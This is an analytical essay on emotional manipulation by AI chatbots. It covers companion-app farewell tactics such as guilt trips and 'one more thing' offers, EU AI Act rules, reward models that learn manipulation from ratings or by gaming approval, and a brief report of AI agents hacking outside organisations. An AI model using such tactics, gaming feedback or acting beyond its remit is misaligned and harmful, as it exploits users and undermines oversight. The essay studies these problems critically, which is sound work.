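Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many of their users say goodbye before they leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how the chatbots reply. They had an AI play the user in six popular apps and say goodbye 200 times in each. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving, with rates from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. In the sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, none did. How often chatbots use such tactics therefore varies widely even within one setting.

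De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for fifteen minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or a reply using one of the five tactics. A later experiment used the same six conditions, but participants only read and judged a short exchange on an imaginary company's app. The researchers recruited 1,186 American adults for this experiment and analysed 1,137 of them. The table combines the results, with judgements on a scale from 0 to 100.

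| Reply to the user's goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Company deserves to be sued | Would stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 17 | 46 |
| Offers "one more thing" | 3.6 | 17 | 43 |
| Complains the user is leaving early | 1.0 | 16 | 48 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 20 | 60 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.9 | 31 | 70 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 1.6 | 37 | 74 |

People rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply. But only two tactics made them reliably more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued: saying the chatbot needed the user, and pretending to grab an arm. A separate question about the company's liability gave a similar result, but with a small increase when the chatbot complained that the user was leaving early. That question is harder to interpret because even the neutral reply, which just ended the conversation, scored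 58.

Offering "one more thing" was by far the most effective tactic, and people blamed the company for it no more than for a plain goodbye. It worked by making people curious, not by making them enjoy the conversation more. The other tactics kept people talking partly because they were annoyed enough to answer back or felt it would be rude to leave. In a sample of people who kept writing after one of the five tactics, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to go.

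The people who judged the tactics had not experienced them. Someone who reads "one more thing" in a two-line exchange cannot tell whether the chatbot had anything to say. A user who stayed to hear it and was only asked her favourite colour might be less forgiving the third time it happened.

### How people judge AI influence

The setting can affect whether people want an AI involved. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 American adults in April 2026 about four uses of AI that responds to people's behaviour and feelings. They were keenest on an agent at home that raises the alarm when an elderly parent falls, followed by one that gives directions to a confused hospital visitor, one that tells a hospital care team about a patient's distress, and one at home that suggests a break to someone overwhelmed by work.

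The most and least popular uses were both in the home, so place alone cannot explain the ranking. The stakes alone cannot explain it either, since the two higher-stakes uses came first and third. The agents also did different jobs, and Mathur and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of place, stakes and job. Nor did they ask about manipulation. A person might reject the agent that suggests breaks because she finds it annoying or does not want it watching her, without thinking it manipulates anyone.

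People also judge an attempt at influence more harshly when it comes from an AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine that a campaign wanted to talk to them, through either a human or a chatbot, about a political issue they cared about. The campaign would openly say that it wanted either to inform or to persuade them. In both countries, people considered the chatbot less acceptable than the human and more of a threat to their autonomy, and they thought less of the organisation using it. They reacted in much the same way when the campaign wanted to persuade rather than inform them.

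Unfamiliarity with chatbots could explain this result, but people may also be responding to a real difference. A volunteer who knocks on doors usually believes in the candidate and may be ashamed if a voter catches them lying. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people expect this kind of sincerity and accountability in politics. Researchers could test whether this expectation explains the result by describing a human caller who reads from a script and doesn't care who wins. The experiment concerned open persuasion, so it doesn't show whether people would think a guilt trip is worse from a chatbot than from a volunteer.

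People who don't know an AI's purpose can be much less critical. In the Google DeepMind experiment, participants who discussed public policy with the model that was covertly steering them rated it above 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. The version instructed to manipulate scored just as high. When asked whether the model's main priority was helping them make the best decision, participants rated that version only slightly lower, at 3.5 compared with 3.6.

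Smith and colleagues tested what happens when people find out during a conversation that an AI is manipulating them. They had 488 people seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about saving towards risky investments. About half saw warnings that identified the manipulative tactics and the aims behind them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the beliefs of those who saw warnings moved 3.3 points towards the AI's aim, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't. People who saw warnings also thought the AI was much less ethical.

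The warnings also reduced people's intention to follow the advice, but by less than they reduced its ethical rating. Apparently some people were willing to use advice from a source they disapproved of. The fall in the ethical rating is partly unsurprising, since the warnings had just told people that the AI was manipulating them. Still, it suggests that if users in some setting don't complain about manipulation, they may just not have noticed it.

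### Why a larger effect need not be a greater wrong

The impact of AI manipulation can differ from how seriously it wrongs people, as it does with the farewell tactics. These experiments therefore aren't enough to rank settings by ethical seriousness or to place finance near the top.

Of the five replies, the one in which the chatbot says it needs the user was the least effective. One participant cheerfully answered that the chatbot was about to stop existing. The chatbot's reply is still objectionable because it is meant to make the user feel responsible for suffering that the company has almost certainly made up.

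Someone who thinks only consequences matter can answer that the tactic is wrong because it might work on somebody. A lonely person who has talked to the chatbot every night for a year could find it much harder to leave than a paid volunteer who met it fifteen minutes ago. This is a good point, but it also means that the experiment should have measured the effect on the most vulnerable users, and how much it harmed them, rather than the average effect.

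The offer of "one more thing" led to four times as many messages as a plain goodbye, and people accepted it about as readily. Accepting it would sometimes be right. The offer would help a user who had asked the chatbot to remind her about a dentist's appointment, but it would be a trick to keep her on the app if the chatbot had nothing to tell her. She might stay equally long in both cases, so the length of her stay can't show which kind of offer it was.

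Comparisons between settings also need to account for which way people moved and how much it harmed them, because an effect makes manipulation worse when it harms the target. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, the neutral agent led to a switch to the best option in 31.7% of cases. That is a larger shift than the manipulative agent's effect on harmful choices in the emotional scenarios, measured against the neutral agent, but nobody would call it the more serious wrong. Similarly, a chatbot that persuades a few people to stop taking their heart medicine has a smaller effect than one that moves many people from one decent savings account to another, but it does far more harm.

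## How laws, developers and human raters judge manipulation by AI

The European Union's AI Act forbids companies to manipulate people with AI in ways that are likely to do significant harm. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2025 and uses the same words for every setting, but setting can still matter when regulators apply it to a particular advertisement, game or therapy app. Their main guide is the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

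### The four conditions of the European ban

A company breaks the ban only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides something they would not otherwise have decided.
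4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act does not define manipulative techniques. The Commission takes them to be techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence or control people's behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy and free choice. Most are covert, but the ban also covers influence that people notice and still cannot resist, so it is wider than the hidden influence criterion. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, and amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones.

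Regulators normally judge whether a technique distorts behaviour by considering how it would affect an average member of the group the system targets. If the system tailors its messages to each user, they can consider its effect on a particular person instead. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small harms add up.

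A health assistant that once tells a healthy adult "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal" almost certainly does not break this ban. If the same assistant says the same words after every meal to someone with an eating disorder, and she stops eating, it probably does break the ban, provided the company could have foreseen the danger.

The ban therefore covers only manipulation that does serious damage. Failing to respect someone's deliberation, which Akbulut and colleagues call "process harm", is not enough to trigger it. The Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly because its fines are the highest in the Act, at up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

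Unlike the AI Act, European consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive commercial practices even when they do no significant harm. A shop whose chatbot falsely says only two coats are left could break consumer law even if nobody loses more than the price of a coat. Consumer law probably doesn't apply if a campaign's chatbot falsely says only two volunteer places are left, because the campaign isn't selling anything, and the harm is too small for the AI Act. Together, these laws are tougher on petty manipulation in shops than elsewhere. This is surprising if people tolerate manipulation in advertising more than manipulation by a friend, but it makes sense if their tolerance is mostly habit.

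### Advertising, therapy and training exercises

The Commission illustrates the limits of the ban with examples from many settings. The table shows some of them.

| System | How the Commission treats it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising tailored to users' preferences | Not manipulative in itself | It can avoid the banned techniques |
| Advertising that secretly reads shoppers' emotions to charge more at a weak moment | Manipulative | It is hidden and works against the shopper |
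| Language course with subliminal techniques | Not manipulative | Learners know about the techniques and freely consent |
| Psychological treatment with subliminal techniques | Allowed | The patient explicitly consents, and the treatment meets legal and medical standards |
| Chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking | Outside the ban | The discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it |
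| Fake phishing messages in security training | Outside the ban, though possibly manipulative | They are temporary and useful, and do no significant harm |

These verdicts are mostly sensible, but the setting matters for a different reason in each. In the language course, consent means that there is no manipulation. In the phishing exercise, the employees may well be manipulated, but not harmfully enough to matter. The first verdict concerns the identification question, whether there is manipulation, while the second concerns its effects. A lawyer can ignore this difference because the ban doesn't apply unless every condition is met, but a developer who wants to train a model not to manipulate people can't, because the two examples would need different labels.

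The smoking example is the least convincing. The Commission does not say whether the smokers know about the subliminal techniques, though it requires explicit consent for very similar techniques in medical treatment. Anyone who thinks manipulation is pro tanto wrong will say the chatbot should ask for consent first, since asking is easy and most people who download such an app would agree.

Advertisers have to meet the same conditions as everyone else under the Act's ban on harmful manipulation. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, says that common and legitimate commercial practices are not harmful manipulation in themselves. But the Commission accepts personalised advertising only if it does not use techniques that the ban covers to subvert people's autonomy or harmfully exploit their weaknesses.

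Therapy was nearly exempted from the ban. *Prohibitions on manipulation and persuasion* quotes a draft that would have exempted systems for approved therapeutic purposes if patients gave specific informed consent, and warns that companies could exploit a vague exception. The final Act mentions medical treatment only in the recital. Marketing an app as a therapist does not exempt it from the ban, and a second ban may also apply. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Therapy under the EU AI Act* points out that a therapeutic chatbot that nudges vulnerable young people into harmful behaviour can fall under Article 5(1)(b), whether or not its provider intended this. That article protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Loneliness does not count, so only the general ban protects a lonely adult with a companion chatbot.

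With companion apps, much depends on harm. The Commission sees no breach of the ban when a humanlike design only makes a companion more appealing, but the ban may apply if the app makes users emotionally dependent and they become suicidal. A chatbot that tells users it needs them whenever they try to leave falls between these cases, and regulators would have to find out how this affects people over months.

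The Commission names settings that call for more care in one case, when a chatbot makes up facts by accident. The chatbot may not count as deceptive if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if it is neither intended nor used for sensitive purposes such as health, education or elections. An invented fact about blood pressure is therefore easier to excuse in a quiz app than in a clinic.

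The ban on harmful manipulation did not change in 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the EU amended the Act in July, mainly by postponing the rules for high-risk systems and banning AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* still lists harmful manipulation first among the prohibited practices.

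Enforcement has only begun. National authorities enforce the ban, and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. The Commission supervises the most capable models separately. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Commission's AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and that the Commission counted harmful manipulation among the "systemic risks" its new rules cover. But the first test of its powers, which Euronews described in October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerned AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked outside organisations, so it will reveal little about how regulators distinguish a guilt trip from an advertisement.

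### What developers can know about the setting

A developer of a general chatbot has to write its rules before knowing where people will use it. The developer can forbid manipulation everywhere, write separate rules for settings such as health and games, or forbid manipulation only when the likely harm passes a threshold, as the AI Act does. It can also combine these approaches, for instance by forbidding serious manipulation everywhere and allowing milder kinds in fiction.

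The Commission expects providers of general chatbots to prevent harmful manipulation through safe design, restrictions on use and clear instructions. It accepts that these measures have limits. For example, a provider may not know whether an employer is using its model to recognise the emotions of staff, which the Act forbids except for medical or safety reasons. The provider may then have to rely largely on its terms of use until it learns of a violation.

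Whoever knows more about the setting may ask the developer to relax a rule. This could be the operator, a business that builds a product on the model, or the user who talks to it. Consider four requests:

- A novelist asks for a speech in which a villain makes his daughter feel guilty for marrying.
- A trainee nurse asks the model to play a patient's pushy relative, so that she can practise staying calm.
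- A man asks for a message that will make his sister feel guilty enough to lend him money.
- A furniture shop instructs its chatbot to make customers feel guilty for leaving without buying.

The daughter in the novelist's request is fictional, so the model would not be manipulating anyone. The nurse is a real target, but she chose the exercise and can stop at any time. The brother and the shop want the model to influence people who have not agreed to it. If the nurse's exercise is innocent because she consented, a user can relax the rule for herself but not for her sister, and an operator cannot relax it for its customers. An operator can still supply relevant facts, for example that its product is a game in which characters lie, but the player has to decide whether to play.

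A shop could not make harmful manipulation legal by paying for a less restricted model. The Commission expects providers to rule out prohibited uses in their contracts and businesses not to bypass providers' safeguards.

### How ratings become a reward

Models also pick up standards from people's ratings, often without any definition of manipulation. Klenk describes the usual method, which has four steps:

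1. People write good answers to sample questions, and developers train a model to imitate them.
2. The model gives several answers to each new question, and people rank these from best to worst.
3. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the rankings and gives every answer a score.
4. Developers adjust the first model by trial and error, so that answers with high scores become more likely.

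To discourage manipulation, developers can also ask people to mark manipulative answers, and lower the scores of answers that they would probably mark.

Suppose raters read 100 transcripts from therapy and 100 from sales (these numbers are invented). In every transcript, the AI says something like "After all the time I've given you, you're just going to leave?" Raters mark this as manipulative in 80 of the therapy transcripts and 30 of the sales ones. The reward model gives the remark 4 points because it tends to keep people talking or buying, then subtracts 10 times the estimated chance that a rater would call it manipulative. A polite goodbye scores 0, so the AI will learn to use guilt wherever that estimated chance is below 40%.

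| What the reward model learns from | Estimated chance: therapy, sales | Score for guilt: therapy, sales |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ratings, 100 therapy and 100 sales | 55%, 55% | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Pooled ratings, 100 therapy and 900 sales | 35%, 35% | +0.5, +0.5 |
| Ratings by setting | 80%, 30% | −4, +1 |
| Written criterion | 90%, 90% | −5, −5 |

If the developer pools ratings from equal numbers of sales and therapy transcripts, the AI learns to avoid using guilt in both settings. If there are nine times as many sales transcripts, it learns to use guilt in both, even on therapy clients, although no one's opinion of guilt has changed.

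Using separate ratings for each setting avoids this accident. The AI then stops using guilt in therapy but keeps using it on shoppers, which is right only if the raters are right to be more lenient about sales. They may have marked the therapist as manipulative more often because guilt does more damage in therapy, or because they are used to pushy selling.

For the last row, the developer gives raters a written criterion based on trickery, which tells them to mark the remark if it tries to make the person feel undeserved guilt. Suppose they now mark 90 transcripts in each group. The original gap must then have come from the raters' standards rather than from differences between the transcripts. If they had still marked 80 and 30, the likely explanation would be that more of the shoppers deserved to feel guilty, perhaps because they had asked the salesperson to stay late and then not turned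 up.

The written criterion also has a drawback. It would penalize a starving villager in a game for reproaching a player who feasts, if the player has done nothing wrong. A developer who wants to keep the villager could replace the single mark for "manipulative" with two questions, whether the villager's words are manipulative and how serious the manipulation is, and base the deduction on the second answer.

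Real reward models take the whole transcript as input, so they may learn to distinguish settings without anyone labelling the settings. They have to infer the setting from clues that can mislead, such as the word "session". If an app offers breathing exercises and then sells a subscription, its transcript contains clues to both settings, and it is hard to predict which standard the model would apply.

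Klenk doubts that raters can judge manipulation reliably, because users have a poor record of spotting it. Raters' judgments may also depend on who they are and the situation they are in. Software that flags manipulation, as some software flags hate speech, would need many facts about the situation that are hard to identify, because words alone do not reveal manipulation. For example, a rater who reads "this offer ends tonight" needs information about the shop to tell whether it does, and a better definition of manipulation would not provide that information.

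Ratings can also reward manipulation directly. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that a system trained on approval, clicks or viewing time can do well by manipulating the people who supply them. For instance, a video service might lead viewers into a long series that they finish only because they have already spent so many hours on it. In the sales example, guilt would have scored +3 instead of +1 if the customers had done the rating themselves and only 10 of the 100 had noticed the tactic. Training would have encouraged the tactic more strongly the better the AI hid it.

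This is a reason not to rely on the targets' ratings alone, though outside raters know less about what the customer expected. A model that passes every test before release may still change if it keeps learning from its users, as an early Microsoft chatbot did. Klenk therefore recommends that developers continue to monitor their systems after release.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

Many definitions of manipulation, including the trickery criterion, require someone who intends it. Klenk describes a problem for this view that arises even without advanced AI. Some websites automatically test different designs on visitors and adopt whichever sells most. If that design makes a subscription tiresome to cancel, customers seem to be manipulated, though the owner asked only for a design that sells.

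*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) examines the same problem in social media. On an imaginary platform, Alice sees photos of her friends at parties and starts to feel that her own life is dull. The algorithm then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, because it has learned that people like her click on such advertisements at such moments. She buys two tickets. The question is whose intention could make this manipulation.

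The intention to manipulate might belong to the company, an employee or the algorithm. Philosophers dispute whether companies have intentions beyond those of their members, and official statements are too carefully controlled to reveal them. Perhaps no employee foresaw what the algorithm would do to Alice, and few people agree that algorithms have intentions. Graff concludes that critics of social media should not rest their case on any of these intentions.

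The AI Act largely avoids the problem, because a harmful effect is enough. The Commission even mentions systems that learn to manipulate from their training data or by "gaming" human feedback. But the Commission excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions against likely harm. So applying the Act still requires some test to distinguish a system that manipulates people from one that happens to mislead someone.

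Carroll and colleagues divide the question into four parts:

- **Incentive:** could the system earn more reward in training by changing what people think or do?
- **Intent:** does the system behave as if it were planning to bring this change about?
- **Covertness:** how far are people unaware of what the system is doing to them?
- **Harm:** are people worse off than they would have been otherwise?

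A companion chatbot trained with rewards for long conversations might say "one more thing" whenever a user tries to leave. Its training gives it an incentive to keep her there. It counts as having intent if it behaves as something that was planning would, whether or not it has a mind. To test this, researchers could block the phrase and see whether the chatbot finds another way to delay her. Covertness is harder to establish, because asking users whether the chatbot influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Nearly all AI systems are also covert to some degree, since few people understand how they work. To measure harm, researchers have to decide what to compare the user with after the conversation. Comparing her with how she was before is inadequate because people change anyway, often for the better, as when the news corrects a false belief.

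None of the four parts works as a definition by itself. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system may have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, while an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance. Harm may not be necessary either, since changing the default on organ donation forms may be a manipulation that benefits people. But incentives are particularly useful to developers, who can change them before the system learns anything. In this example, they could stop rewarding the length of conversations without first settling what manipulation is.

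Under Klenk's indifference criterion, all that matters is whether the chatbot says "one more thing" to show the user a reason or just to keep her talking. Klenk suggests testing this by considering what the system would have said to the same user if it had aimed to show her reasons. If it would have said goodbye, that is a sign of indifference. The test is promising for AI because researchers can train a second copy of a model with a different goal and compare the two, which they can't do with a salesperson. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a reason for a particular user.

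Klenk raises a more serious worry that all generative AI might be manipulative. Language models learn to predict text, and that task doesn't require the text to be true or to give anyone a reason. If this makes every answer indifferent, then even a correct explanation of how to change a tyre is manipulation, and the criterion can't separate legitimate uses of AI from illegitimate ones.

This objection has a partial answer. The criterion also requires an aim to affect someone, and a model that only predicts text has no such aim. But developers then train the model to win people's approval, which does seem to be an effect on people. If raters check facts and reward explanations that help people decide for themselves, showing reasons is part of why the model answers as it does, which isn't so if they reward whatever pleases them. Indifference would then depend on the training and vary from one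 model to another, as a useful criterion requires. One can also accept that much AI output is manipulative and say that most of it is harmless, but a regulator could do very little with so broad a label.

Graff proposes setting aside the label "manipulation". On the "autonomy risk view", online influence is pro tanto wrong (wrong in that respect, though other reasons may outweigh it) if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it. This resembles negligence, in that a housing company whose building collapses on its tenants is at fault whatever it intended. Autonomy here means being able to act for good reasons and making choices that fit one's own commitments and plans. Alice, for example, had decided to spend her evenings learning French. She may have had a good reason to go to the concert, but if the platform plays on her insecurity night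 after night, she will be living by reasons that are not really hers.

Graff writes about social media feeds, but the argument also applies to a chatbot that keeps someone up past her bedtime. It also explains why some settings are innocent, without needing a special rule for them. A poker program that bluffs gives its opponent a false belief for a few minutes, which hardly threatens her control of her life. The argument explains petty wrongs less well. A chatbot that once tricks someone out of five pounds leaves her life about as autonomous as before, but she still has a legitimate complaint.

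The three proposals would probably give the same verdict on the companion chatbot. They differ more on an assistant that frightens a smoker with true facts, chosen only because they work. The indifference criterion counts this as manipulation, even if the facts happen to be excellent reasons to stop. On Graff's account it may be unobjectionable, since the smoker acts for a good reason and was already planning to stop. Carroll and colleagues' questions would give a mixed result, because there is an incentive but no obvious harm.

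### One strict rule or different rules by setting

The case for a single strict rule is stronger for AI than for people, because an AI system can use the same tactic on far more people. A salesperson might use guilt on twenty customers a day. If an AI system used it in a million conversations a day, and it seriously harmed one person in 100,000, it would seriously harm ten people a day. Someone checking a few hundred transcripts would probably miss all of them. A tactic we tolerate from a salesperson may therefore be too harmful to allow in a widely used AI system.

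A chatbot's setting is also much less stable than a shop assistant's. A user may ask for a story about a gambler, then for advice on the gambler's debts, and then mention that the debts are her own. If the rules for fiction allowed the AI to play on her fears, it would have to detect when the fiction ended, but a strict rule that applied in every setting would not require this.

Companies could also choose whichever label suited them. If the rules for entertainment are looser than those for health, a company with a mood-tracking app has a reason to call it entertainment.

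But a rule that is strict in every context forbids many things that people want and are entitled to have. A poker program that isn't allowed to bluff is useless to poker players. A murder mystery needs suspects who lie, and a company training its staff to recognise phishing has to send them deceptive messages. Shielding these people from all manipulation may not show them more respect than letting them choose it.

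Health support is the most difficult case. Klenk points out that some people may willingly use a health assistant that manipulates them effectively, but leaves open whether this would be legitimate. Someone who has failed to stop smoking five times may reasonably choose an assistant that shames them over one that informs them. But users may be ill, or become so attached to the assistant that they would agree to anything it suggested.

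Defenders of a strict rule could reply that it only needs a narrower definition of manipulation, one that excludes bluffs and stories. This would work if the definition depended on what the user had agreed to, but not if it simply exempted games and fiction, because a game can contain a real sales pitch. The best strict rule and the best flexible rule then look rather similar. Both forbid manipulation by default, with exceptions for people who knowingly chose it, can easily stop, and do not risk much more than they agreed to.

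Such a rule would not excuse the furniture shop for using guilt to sell, no matter how common that is, because its customers came to look at sofas. Psychological treatment would need permission in advance, which is close to what the Commission already requires.

Permission would need limits. Suppose in January a user asks her health assistant to shame her whenever she orders a takeaway. In March it tells her, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal," and she laughs and cooks the next evening. By June she is skipping meals and apologising to the assistant for being hungry. She has never withdrawn her permission, but she gave it to get help with eating better, so the assistant should stop shaming her.
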